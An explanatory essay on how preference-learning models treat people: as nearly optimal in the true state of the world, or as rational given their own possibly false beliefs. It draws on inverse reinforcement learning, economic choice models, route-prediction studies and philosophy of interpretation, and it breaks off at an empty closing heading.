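# Modelling people as rational given their own beliefs, and as optimal given the true state

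## Acting well on the facts and acting well on one's beliefs

A system that learns what people want by watching what they do needs a model of how wants lead to actions. Economists, psychologists and machine-learning researchers have all built such models. Some models assume that people choose nearly the best action for the situation they are really in, while others assume that people choose nearly the best action for the situation they believe they are in. The two kinds of model give the same predictions unless someone is uncertain or mistaken about their situation.

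The philosopher Bernard Williams described a simple mistake of this kind in *Internal and external reasons*, an essay in the collection *Moral Luck* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in a bottle is gin, but it is petrol. Williams found it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it; the natural thing to say is that he only thinks he has one. But if he does drink it, his wish for gin and his belief about the bottle explain the act just as they would if the belief were true. Williams concluded that the man has no reason to drink it, but that in drinking it he acts rationally "relative to his false belief". Other philosophers distinguish two kinds of reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* calls a reason subjective if it applies to the circumstances as the person understands them, and objective if it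 applies to the circumstances as they are.

Suppose an onlooker sees the man drink and tries to work out what he wants. If the onlooker assumes that the man knows what is in the bottle, they must conclude that he wants to drink petrol, and they would pour him more if they wanted to help. An onlooker who allows that the man may think the petrol is gin can explain the act by an ordinary wish for gin.

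### The parts of a decision

Suppose Ruth wants a coffee late one afternoon. The café on the corner is close but may have shut, while the one at the station is further away but always open.

The **state** is everything about the situation that affects an action's outcome. Here, it is whether the corner café is open. Ruth has two **actions**, walking to the corner and walking to the station. Her **reward function** assigns a number to each combination of state and action to represent what she wants. Suppose coffee adds 10 to her reward, while walking from home to the corner subtracts 2, from home to the station subtracts 5, and from the corner to the station subtracts 6.

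The **action value**, or Q-value, is the total reward Ruth can expect from taking an action now and acting well afterwards. If she finds the corner café shut, acting well means walking on to the station, so the value of setting out for the corner is 10 − 2 − 6 = 2.

| | Corner café open | Corner café shut |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the corner | 8 | 2 |
| Walk to the station | 5 | 5 |

When rewards are further apart in time, most models also apply discounting. They multiply a reward by a factor between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Ruth's walk is too short for this to matter.

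A **policy** is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. According to the table, Ruth's best policy is to go to the corner if the café there is open and to the station if it is shut. But she cannot follow this policy from her flat, because she cannot see the café door.

What she can see is a light in the café window. That is an **observation**: something a person perceives, which may reveal the state only in part. Her **belief**, written $b(s)$, is a probability distribution over the possible states, and a policy for someone in her position gives the probability of each action for each belief. Suppose that before looking out she thought it 60 per cent likely that the café was open. Suppose too that the light is on 90 per cent of the time when the café is open, and 30 per cent of the time when it is shut, because the staff stay on to clean. Bayes' rule tells her how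 to revise the belief. She multiplies the old probability of each state by the probability of seeing the light in that state, and rescales so that the results add up to one:

$$b_{\text{new}}(s) \propto P(o \mid s)\, b_{\text{old}}(s)$$

For "open" this gives 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and for "shut" 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Her new belief that the café is open is 0.54 / 0.66, or about 82 per cent. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) uses the same rule to model how a person's beliefs change as they see more of a scene.

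The rule does not guarantee a true belief. This evening the café is shut and the staff are mopping the floor. Ruth has handled her evidence correctly but is still fairly confident that the café is open. Given her belief, the walk to the corner is worth 0.82 × 8 + 0.18 × 2, or about 6.9, which is more than the station's 5. (She can use a plain average because she will find out whether the café is open when she gets to the door.) Since the café is in fact shut, the walk is actually worth 2.

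### Choice with errors

People do not always take the better option, even when they know which it is. The usual way to model this is to treat a person as **Boltzmann-rational**, meaning that they choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)}$$

$\beta$ is the **rationality coefficient**. Suppose Ruth knows that the corner café is open, so her options are worth 8 and 5. She goes to the corner 57 per cent of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1, and 95 per cent of the time if it is 1. If $\beta$ is zero she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability that she chooses the better option approaches 100 per cent.

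With two options, the odds of choosing the better one under this formula depend only on $\beta$ times the difference in value, so mistakes that lose a lot of value are rarer than those that lose little. Doubling all the rewards while halving $\beta$ does not change behaviour, so a person who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly looks the same under this model as one who cares half as much and chooses with twice the precision.

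The randomness can be interpreted in different ways. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treated the coefficient as the observer's degree of confidence in the person's ability to pick good actions. Economists arrived at the same formula from different assumptions. Rawat and Rust's survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), explains that economists usually suppose that the person makes no errors and that each choice also reflects passing preferences the observer cannot see. If those hidden preferences follow a particular bell-like curve (the extreme value distribution), the choices look Boltzmann-rational to the observer. The formula remains standard in robotics, where *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes two common practices, fixing the coefficient in advance or estimating it along with the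 rewards.

### From actions back to wants

So far the reasoning has run from wants to actions. **Inverse reinforcement learning** runs it the other way, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward function and searches for a good policy, hence the "inverse".) Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Ramachandran and Amir recast the problem in terms of probability, so that the person observed no longer had to be infallible. The observer starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function $R$, asks how likely the observed actions would be if $R$ were the true one, and combines the two by Bayes' rule:

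$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

The last factor is the action likelihood, the probability of an observed action under a model of the person. The Boltzmann formula again gives this probability, with the action values computed for the candidate $R$.

Suppose an onlooker knows that the corner café is shut, sees Ruth set out for it, and considers two explanations. The first is that she wants coffee and has the rewards given above. The second is that she doesn't care about coffee but likes the walk to the corner, which is worth 3 more to her than the station road whether or not the café is open. The onlooker starts out 90 per cent sure that she wants coffee, and sets $\beta$ to 1.

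If the onlooker assumes that Ruth knows the café is shut, a coffee drinker would go to the corner only 5 per cent of the time and a stroller 95 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of coffee falls from 90 per cent to about 31 per cent. If the onlooker instead assumes that Ruth holds the belief she formed from the lit window, and applies the formula to the values she expects, a coffee drinker would go to the corner 87 per cent of the time. The probability of coffee stays at about 89 per cent.

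Both calculations are correct, and they use the same act, prior and candidate rewards. They differ only in their model of what Ruth knows. The machine-learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans used a closed café to make the same point in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. An observer who assumes the traveller has full knowledge will infer that the traveller wanted something else, such as a walk. The opposite error is also possible, because a sensible plan can look irrational when a person has more information than the observer supposes. If Ruth had known that the café was shut and gone for the stroll, the second onlooker would have been misled instead.

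This distinction matters for **value learning**, the project of having an AI system learn what people want instead of being told. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which introduced a paper by Nate Soares on the subject, motivated the work by noting that a very capable machine will do what its program specifies, which may fit its makers' intentions poorly. Inverse reinforcement learning is one proposed approach, and Steinhardt and Evans name Russell as its most notable advocate. Its weakness is that nobody observes a reward function directly. A system can check its predictions of what people will do, but it has no record of what they truly want to check its inferences against, so it relies on the choice model to infer wants from behaviour. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), listed perfect optimality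 and Boltzmann rationality among the most common choice models, and warned that the true relation between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any model then in use.

Prior knowledge of a person's preferences can help an observer recognise when the person is acting on a false belief. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines a shopper called Ben who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can holds tuna. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies has good reason to suspect a mistake. Without such knowledge, the act is consistent with both explanations, and it is hard to say how far actions alone can ever separate beliefs from preferences.

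### What a person can be wrong about

Ruth's mistake was about the **current state**. She thought there was an open café at the end of her walk. The man with the petrol made the same sort of mistake. In *Assisted Perception*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020) studied similar errors in people who steer vehicles or machines. A delayed video feed or a distorting mirror can mislead these operators about where things are, but they may still choose sensibly for the position they think they are in.

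A person can also see the situation correctly but be wrong about **how the world responds to actions**. A driver may know exactly where the car is on an icy road and still brake as if the road were dry. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) call a person's own idea of how actions change the state an internal dynamics model. They cite a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how a thrown object will move. A person's behaviour may be nearly optimal under their internal dynamics model even when it is poor under the real dynamics. Economists often rule out this kind of error by assuming rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs about what follows from their actions match the actual probabilities.

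Finally, people can be wrong about **what they themselves will do later**. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled people who discount the future so steeply at short delays that their preferences reverse. Such a person takes 100 dollars now over 110 tomorrow, yet prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30. In one simulation, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, wrongly believing that she will walk past it. When she gets close, she gives in to temptation and goes in. Beth has similar preferences and discounts the future in the same way, but she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it.

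Each error affects a different part of the action value. A mistaken belief about the state gives the calculation the wrong starting point, a mistaken internal dynamics model gives it the wrong consequences, and a mistaken forecast of one's own conduct makes it wrong about how well one will act afterwards. An observer can model any one of these errors while assuming the others are absent, so "modelling false beliefs" may mean different things in different papers.

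### The two assumptions

Baker and colleagues compare the two assumptions in one study, using a main model in which people act on their beliefs and a simpler alternative, "TrueBel", in which they know the true state.

The **true-state model** assumes that a person acts nearly optimally for the actual state and the actual rules of the environment:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)$$

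The **belief-based model** assumes that a person acts nearly optimally for what they believe, true or false, where $Q(b,a)$ is the total reward to expect from an action if those beliefs were correct (though Reddy and colleagues, in *Assisted Perception*, instead average the policy for each known state, weighted by the person's belief in that state):

$$P(a \mid b) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(b,a)\big)$$

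## Modelling people as nearly optimal in the true state

The main practical argument for the true-state model is that everything in it except the reward function concerns the outside world, where an observer can measure it. An observer can find out whether the corner café is open, but cannot look up what Ruth believes about it. If a model leaves beliefs free, almost any wish could explain why a man drinks petrol, given a strange enough belief about what is in the bottle. Assuming that his beliefs match the facts removes that freedom and makes his behaviour much better evidence of what he wants.

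The model has also been used for a long time. Machine-learning researchers and economists developed it separately, for different purposes, and ended up with nearly the same equations.

### From perfect experts to noisy ones

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell addressed the problem that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action equally good. They suggested choosing a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

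Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), treated the expert as trying to maximise a weighted sum of known features. For a driver, these might be miles of motorway and number of left turns. If a learner's routes match the expert's on the average of each feature, the learner earns as much reward as the expert whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore do as well as the expert without finding out exactly what the expert wants.

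Real demonstrations contain errors, and there may be no set of weights that makes them optimal. Ramachandran and Amir dealt with this by applying the Boltzmann formula to each action. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to whole paths:

$$P(\text{path}) \propto \exp\big(\text{total reward of the path}\big)$$

Ziebart and colleagues derived this formula using entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Many distributions over paths match the average features of the observed trips. They chose the one with the greatest entropy, because any other would favour some paths over others in ways that the features do not justify. The reward weights are the numbers in the calculation that make the distribution match those averages.

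Switching from actions to paths changes the predicted probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch of road. The path formula gives each route a probability of one third. The action formula gives each of the two roads out of A a probability of one half, so the route with its own first road gets one half and the other two get a quarter each.

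Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest from the start and destination. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. A model that always chose the fastest route scored 72.4 per cent, and the action-by-action model scored 77.3 per cent. Most of the improvement over the fastest-route model therefore came from learning drivers' preferences rather than from the exact treatment of their errors. All of these models used one road map and did not allow for drivers who did not know a road.

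### Reasons the observer cannot see

Economists had started on the problem earlier, when John Rust published a model in 1987 of when to replace an engine. It became a founding work of **dynamic discrete choice**, the study of repeated choices among a few options with future effects. Rust extended Daniel McFadden's work on single choices. People who appear to an observer to be in the same state do different things, even though each state normally has only one optimal action. Rust explained the difference by temporary preferences that the observer cannot see.

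Rawat and Rust set out the resulting model, in which the reward for an action is $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. Here $r(s,a)$ is the lasting preference that the observer wants to learn, and $\varepsilon(a)$ is an influence on this occasion only, such as a letter that Ruth needs to post near the station. Ruth knows $\varepsilon(a)$ before she chooses.

Let $V(s)$ be the total reward that a person can expect from state $s$ onwards, before the passing influences there have become known. Let $p(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$, and let $\gamma$ be the discount factor. Leaving the passing influence aside, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of where it leads:

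$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The person takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. Now assume that the influences are independent of each other and of past ones, and that each follows the extreme value distribution, so that the probability of a value no greater than $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-\beta x})$. (A constant shift, left out here, brings the average to zero.) The probability that no action is worth more than some amount $m$ is the product of the separate probabilities:

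$$\prod_a \exp\big(-e^{-\beta (m - Q(s,a))}\big) = \exp\Big(-e^{-\beta m} \sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}\Big)$$

Action $a$ wins if it is worth exactly $m$ and all the others are worth less. Adding up over every possible $m$ gives the probability that the person chooses it:

$$P(a \mid s) = \int \beta e^{-\beta (m - Q(s,a))} \exp\Big(-e^{-\beta m} \sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}\Big)\, dm = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

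This is the Boltzmann formula again, which machine-learning researchers call the softmax rule. Here $\beta$ measures how small the passing influences are, not how careful the person is.

The product two lines above also gives the value of being in a state. It has the same form as the distribution of a single influence, but moved up by $\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. That amount is therefore the average worth of the best action. Writing out $Q$ in full gives the **soft Bellman equation**:

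$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a \exp\Big(\beta \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\Big]\Big)$$

The ordinary Bellman equation, which defines optimal behaviour without hidden influences, has a maximum where this one has the logarithm of a sum. When Ruth knows that the corner café is open, her options are worth 8 and 5, and with $\beta$ at 1 the soft value of her position is 8.05. This is slightly more than 8 because she sometimes has a passing reason to prefer the station and can act on it.

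To use the equation, an observer proposes a reward function, guesses $V$ and computes the right-hand side, then replaces $V$ with the result and repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. The softmax rule then gives the likelihood of the observed actions, and the observer adjusts the reward function to raise that likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir's method differs in that it calculates action values as if all later choices will be optimal, whereas the soft equation includes the same passing influences at every future step.

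### A taste for randomness or a hidden reason

The same two formulas follow from a different story, in which the person values unpredictability for its own sake. Suppose that a person chooses the probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximise expected value plus a bonus for entropy:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$$

The probabilities must add up to one, so at the maximum, equal small increases in any of them must bring equal gains. This gives $\log \pi(a) = \beta Q(s,a)$ plus a constant, which is the softmax rule. Substituting this into the sum gives $\frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, as before. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) accordingly treats the economists' model and the maximum-entropy model as mathematically the same, with two different motivations.

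Rawat and Rust contrast this taste for random policies with the economists' explanation that people have hidden reasons. They doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour, and this doubt seems fair. Ziebart and colleagues did not need people to care about it, since they used entropy to keep the observer from assuming too much. Rawat and Rust also mention a third interpretation, by Matějka and McKay, in which the entropy term represents the effort of finding out about the options before a single choice. This interpretation already depends on what the person knows.

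These explanations agree on the probability of every action, so choices alone cannot show which is correct. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to help. If Ruth walks to the station although she knows the corner café is open, she may have made a mistake, or she may have a letter to post. Turning her round would help if it was a mistake, but get in her way if she has a letter to post.

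### Rational expectations

The probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ in these equations are the person's own expectations. Economists usually assume these match the actual frequencies, an assumption called rational expectations. People can still be surprised under this assumption. For example, a commuter may be late on any given morning, but does not underestimate the travel time year after year.

What the assumption buys is a large reduction in the number of unknowns. Take a problem with 100 states and two actions. Observed behaviour supplies at most 100 independent choice probabilities. By Rawat and Rust's count, the rewards, the discount factor and the expectations together contain 20,101 unknown numbers, of which 20,000 are expectations. Under rational expectations, the observer can estimate those 20,000 by recording which states follow which actions, and then treat them as known. (More than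 one reward function will still fit unless the observer makes further assumptions.)

Some newer methods make the assumption less visibly. They don't estimate the probabilities, but use the recorded sequences of state, action and next state directly in the calculation. Rawat and Rust give the example of people who read serialised fiction and decide after each episode whether to continue. Nobody knows how to write down what a reader expects of the next episode, so the method uses the episodes that came next. Rawat and Rust point out that this still assumes readers' expectations were correct on average.

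Economists accept the assumption because they want to predict behaviour under conditions that have not yet occurred. For instance, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred what Danish car buyers want from their behaviour under very high taxes on new cars, then used the result to predict the effects of lower taxes. Such predictions can sometimes be tested. Rawat and Rust cite two studies, by Todd and Wolpin (2006) and by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), that fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. This is better evidence for a model than a close fit to past choices, because a model that fits past choices by assuming preferences people don't have would often give wrong predictions once conditions changed.

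### Routes on Google Maps

The largest published application is to route choice. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model with 360 million parameters on 110 million trips in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Each road segment is a state, each turn is an action, and a route's reward is the sum of its segments' rewards. They compared the best route under the learned rewards with the one each traveller took. The baseline was the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads.

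Barnes and colleagues describe the result as a 16 to 24 per cent improvement in route quality, measured by exact matches with the traveller's route. For cars worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from about 43 to 50 per cent, a relative gain of 16 per cent. The 24 per cent gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the team could test only in some regions. Nobody asked the travellers whether the new routes were better. Still, the improvement in predicting what people do is substantial at this scale, and the team achieved it without modelling any driver's beliefs.

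Everyday driving suits the true-state model well. People drive the same roads repeatedly and find out within minutes whether a route was slow. They bear the consequences of a bad choice themselves, so they have a reason to learn from it. Roads also change slowly enough for last month's experience to remain useful. The trips in this study came from people who had navigation switched on, which gave them current information and brought their beliefs closer to the facts. However, some trips may reflect the app's suggestions more than the driver's own preferences.

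A model can predict trips better by learning rewards that are not drivers' preferences. In the nine trial areas, a neural network that used general road features matched 46 per cent of car trips. Adding a separate parameter for every road segment raised this to 50 per cent. Barnes and colleagues found that these parameters tend to identify errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. Drivers went through, and the model gave the gated segment a large positive reward. In Spokane, the map showed a road as drivable where posts block the way, and the model gave that segment a large negative reward. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will learn some rewards that are not true preferences.

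### Still in use in 2026

The true-state model is still used. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a robot arm for people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and helps them reach it. The robot does this by treating the user as Boltzmann-rational, with a reward for getting closer to the object and a small penalty for effort. The user can see the arm's position and the task lasts about ten seconds, so the user has little to be wrong about.

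Users can be wrong about the robot, however. When two objects lay close together and the robot took the shortest path, participants in a simulation recognised in only 38 per cent of trials that it had understood them. They recognised this in at least 96 per cent of trials when the robot moved in a way that made its guess obvious. With a real arm, the clearer motion reduced users' effort by 27 per cent. The user model contains the arm's position and the user's goal but not the user's beliefs about the robot, so it cannot represent people who keep steering because they do not realise they can stop. The experiment does not isolate this effect, since the robot also followed a different path, but Liu and colleagues attribute the lower effort to what users could tell about the robot.

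In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present a method that chooses a series of environments with different rules, such as different object masses or friction, and asks an expert to demonstrate the task in each. Their main results rely on the stronger assumption that the expert acts optimally under whichever rules apply, with a known amount of randomness.

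### Where a false belief goes

A model that leaves out false beliefs has to explain their effects in some other way. Suppose the drivers in a town care only about time, and lose 1 unit of reward for every five minutes on the road. The ring road takes 20 minutes and the road through the centre takes 25. Roadworks on the ring road finished last night, but the drivers have not heard and expect it to take 30 minutes. With $\beta$ at 1, 73 per cent of them drive through the centre.

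An observer who assumes that the drivers know the true times sees most of the town choose the slower road. If the observer also assumes that the drivers only want to save time, no positive value of $\beta$ can produce this majority. The best fit is a $\beta$ of zero, which makes the drivers look as if they choose at random, so the observer mistakes the effect of their false belief for noise.

A more flexible model also allows people to prefer one road to another. It fits the behaviour perfectly by assigning the route through the centre an extra 2 units of value, or ten minutes, which is exactly the size of the drivers' error about the ring road. The model therefore represents their false belief as a **strange preference**, and a route planner that followed this preference would keep sending people through the centre. Once drivers learn about the roadworks, 73 per cent will take the ring road,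 but the model will still predict that 73 per cent will avoid it.

A model can fit people's choices well and still infer the wrong reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a short proof that a perfect fit always exists if every action has some chance of being chosen. The observer sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability. If people do not choose as the model assumes, this reward is still well defined, but it may not be the one they have. The gate in Nottingham is an example from real data, although in that case the drivers were right and the map was wrong.

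### How far experience helps

Defenders of the true-state model can reply that such errors are small where it matters. The drivers who try the ring road will discover the truth on the first morning, and within weeks most of the town will know. Individual mistakes also tend to differ in direction. If some people overestimate a journey and others underestimate it, their errors look mainly like noise in a large body of data, and the model already allows for noise. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to experts who are not quite optimal, and show that the extra error is proportional to how far the expert falls short, so it is limited when people are nearly optimal.

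This is a good defence of the Pittsburgh taxi study and of most of what Google Maps does, but it depends on mistakes being independent or short-lived. If everyone shares a mistake, more data only gives a more precise measurement of the mistaken behaviour. Experience also doesn't correct a belief that keeps people away from the evidence against it. A driver who is certain that the ring road is slow never takes it, so never learns otherwise. People make some decisions, such as choosing a pension, too rarely to get much practice.

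Even long practice with constant feedback may not make people's choices optimal. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025), in a study that Rawat and Rust cite, examined where professional tennis players aim their serves. These players have hit the same shot many thousands of times and learned the result within seconds. Tennis is unusual in that an observer can reasonably take the reward as known, since a server wants to win the game, and can therefore try to infer the server's beliefs. Anderson et al. found that the players' choices were not optimal, and attributed this to distorted beliefs about how serve direction affects the chance of winning. Their conclusion depends on the assumed reward and on restrictions on the form the beliefs can take.

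## The case for reading people as rational by their own beliefs

To explain why professional tennis players aim their serves badly, Anderson et al. assumed that the players want to win and looked for the mistake in their beliefs. Several philosophers have argued that everyone who explains an action does something like this. On their view, a bodily movement counts as an action only if a belief and a desire together make it sensible. A man whose arm jerks in a spasm has not acted, but a man who raises his arm because he wants a taxi and believes that one is coming has, even if the car turns out not to be a taxi.

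If these philosophers are right, the belief-based model describes what it is to act for a reason. The true-state model is then a special case that applies when people know the facts.

### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson asked how someone with no dictionary and no prior knowledge of a speaker's mind could understand what the speaker says, a task he called **radical interpretation**. Suppose a stranger looks out at the rain and utters a sentence. It may mean that it is raining, or, if the stranger has a very odd belief about the weather, that the sun is shining. What people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe, so an interpreter who knows neither can't work out either one from the utterance alone.

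Davidson's solution was the **principle of charity**, by which the interpreter assumes the speaker is largely consistent and right, and works out what the speaker's words mean on that basis. In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) quotes Davidson's aim of finding the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", by the interpreter's own standards. W. V. Quine had earlier given translators a weaker maxim, that a startlingly false assertion probably reflects a hidden difference of language.

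Davidson's principle of charity is not optional, as Avramides (2025) puts it in *Charity Goes Deep*. Davidson did not mean it as a kindness, or as a guess about how clever strangers usually are. He also thought that the causes of a belief help to settle what it is about. If rain regularly causes a certain belief, that is a reason to count it as a belief about rain. Lepore (1998), in *Conceptual schemes*, explains that this is why Davidson's interpreter must always find a speaker's beliefs largely true. McGinn, in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, objected that if interpretation guaranteed that our beliefs are mostly true, nobody could seriously wonder whether the external world exists, and people do. McGinn preferred to begin with what the speaker perceives and attribute beliefs only afterwards.

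The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into a principle of coherence, that a person's attitudes fit together, and a principle of correspondence, that their beliefs fit the world. Both models assume coherence. The true-state model also assumes correspondence in every case, while the belief-based model allows for false beliefs where a person has been misled.

### What Karl ought to believe

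Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his whole history, and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. He used this thought experiment to ask how the physical facts about a person settle the mental ones, not as a practical method. He proposed six principles that connect these facts, two of which matter most here.

His **Rationalization Principle** connects attitudes to behaviour. The action Karl takes at a given moment should have the highest expected utility of all the actions available to him, meaning the best average outcome calculated with Karl's own probabilities. This is the belief-based model with no allowance for error.

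Lewis's version of charity covers the step from evidence to belief. Lewis thought the interpreter should allow for Karl's circumstances and ascribe to him the errors that the interpreter would have made with the same evidence and training. He considered this more charitable than crediting Karl with the interpreter's own beliefs. Some common method of learning should lead from the interpreter's evidence to the interpreter's beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to Karl's. By this principle, Ruth, who saw a light in the café window, thinks the café is open, because most people who saw the light would think so too.

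This partly answers the complaint that a model with free beliefs can explain any act by any wish, because Lewis ties beliefs to evidence. An observer who says that Ruth is walking to the corner to buy diamonds has to say what gave her the idea that the café sells them. To do that, the observer needs to know what evidence she has had. Lewis could give his imaginary interpreter Karl's whole past, but no real observer has that much information.

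Lewis also thought that Davidson relied too heavily on speech. In the method Lewis favoured, the interpreter first infers a person's beliefs and desires from all their behaviour, including speech, and then works out what their words mean. An observer in inverse reinforcement learning also has to infer beliefs and desires from what people do, and may never hear them speak.

### The intentional stance

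Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, turned the same idea into a strategy for prediction. People can predict what an alarm clock will do by ignoring its materials and assuming that it will work as designed. When they predict what a person will do, they take the **intentional stance**. They treat the person as a rational agent, work out what that agent ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to pursue its goals. Dennett holds that having beliefs is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

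Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs is to start by crediting people with every truth that bears on their interests and that their experience has made available to them. Attributing a false belief takes a special explanation, which consists mainly of true beliefs. For example, someone believes a false rumour because they know that Jones told them, that Jones is clever and that Jones was not trying to deceive them. Dennett guessed that, if beliefs could be counted, the rule would cover more than nine-tenths of a person's beliefs.

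On this account, an observer can use the true-state model by default and depart from it where something has prevented the person from learning the facts. The town's drivers know where the ring road is and what its speed limit is, but they don't know that the roadworks there have ended, because that happened only last night.

Dennett also saw that the strategy can be made to fit anything. The lectern in his lecture hall, for example, might believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there, so it rationally keeps still. He rejected this explanation because it predicted nothing the audience did not already know, and because he had chosen the belief and the desire to fit the result. Likewise, the beliefs in a model of a person have to predict what the person does next. If an observer adjusts them after each action until the action looks sensible, the fit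 is no evidence for those beliefs.

### People who reason badly

The best-known objection is that people make systematic reasoning errors, yet others still understand them. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), first published in the early 1980s, gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands over two cents too little in change. People would first assume that he is not yet good at sums, rather than that he is cheating or believes a quarter is worth 23 cents. But an ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so a theory that defines belief by ideal rationality cannot describe the boy's mistake.

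The boy acts sensibly on a false belief about how much change he owes, but nothing he saw or heard led him to that belief. An interpreter who asks what a good reasoner would conclude from the boy's evidence would predict that he gives the right change. Stich's other cases are even harder to explain as rational. An astronaut can see an asteroid through the window and knows that its gravity will affect the craft, but forgets to allow for it when setting the controls. A man called Smith, who has no false belief, buys a chocolate bar and eats it although he knows it will give him a week of painful hives.

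Stich found two replies in Dennett's writings. One is that talk of belief breaks down when people are irrational, so an interpreter has to fall back on explaining how the person is built. Stich thought this plainly wrong, since we can coherently say that a man has miscalculated his bank balance. The other is to start with an ideal agent and then weaken it, by giving it a limited memory or faulty reasoning. Dennett had doubts about this, and compared fixing an allowed level of error with adding a rule to chess that permits up to a certain number of illegal moves per game. But in *True Believers* he accepts that an interpreter starts from perfect rationality and revises downwards as circumstances require. He adds that when people deceive themselves or seem to contradict themselves, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

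Dennett also suggested that evolution would have made people mostly rational. Stich answered that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids every similar food will form many false beliefs about what is poisonous, but may live longer as a result.

Stich himself thinks that interpreters measure other people against themselves, not against an ideal. He compares two factory employees. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. His data implied the danger, but only through a theorem that nobody had yet proved, so it is easy to see how he missed it. Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes, fails to give the order. He says he saw the light, remembered the rule and was paying attention, but it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. People will suspect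 Otto of a hidden motive, because they cannot imagine making that mistake themselves.

This seems to describe everyday practice better, and it weakens charity without abolishing it. Otto's case shows that some failures of reason still lead interpreters to look for another belief or desire. The usual reply to Stich is therefore that charity is a matter of degree. In *Rationality and Charity*, Thagard and Nisbett (1983) compared stricter and looser versions and argued that the strict ones block the understanding of human behaviour and hinder efforts to improve it. A teacher who insisted that the boy's change was correct given the boy's own beliefs would never teach him to subtract. Thagard and Nisbett defended a moderate principle, which lets an interpreter call someone irrational when the evidence supports it. Lewis had already allowed for this by asking only that people more or less conform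 to his principles. He mentioned the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a case that no interpretation may fit perfectly.

The Boltzmann formula is one way to relax the ideal of rationality, but it allows only for random errors. Stich had in mind errors regular enough for psychologists to predict, which a single rationality coefficient cannot represent.

### A rule of interpretation and a fact about people

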